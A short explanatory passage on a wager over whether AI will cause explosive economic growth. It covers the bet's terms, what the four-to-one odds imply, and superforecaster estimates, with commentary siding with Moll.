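The terms rule out some misleading ways of winning. Output per person has to be 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

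At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, which isn't either side's forecast. If they are betting to make money, MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower. MacAskill's side could think it is well above 20 percent, because an extra dollar may be worth less to them if they win and the country has suddenly become much richer. MacAskill's own winnings would go to charity.

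*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. The tournament's superforecasters would presumably side with him too, because they gave only a 2.5 percent chance to 15 percent growth in world output in any year of this century. If Moll loses, the past 150 years of steady growth will have been a poor guide to the next seven years. If he wins, forecasts of explosive growth by the early 2030s will have failed, but forecasts for 2050 or 2100 could still be right.
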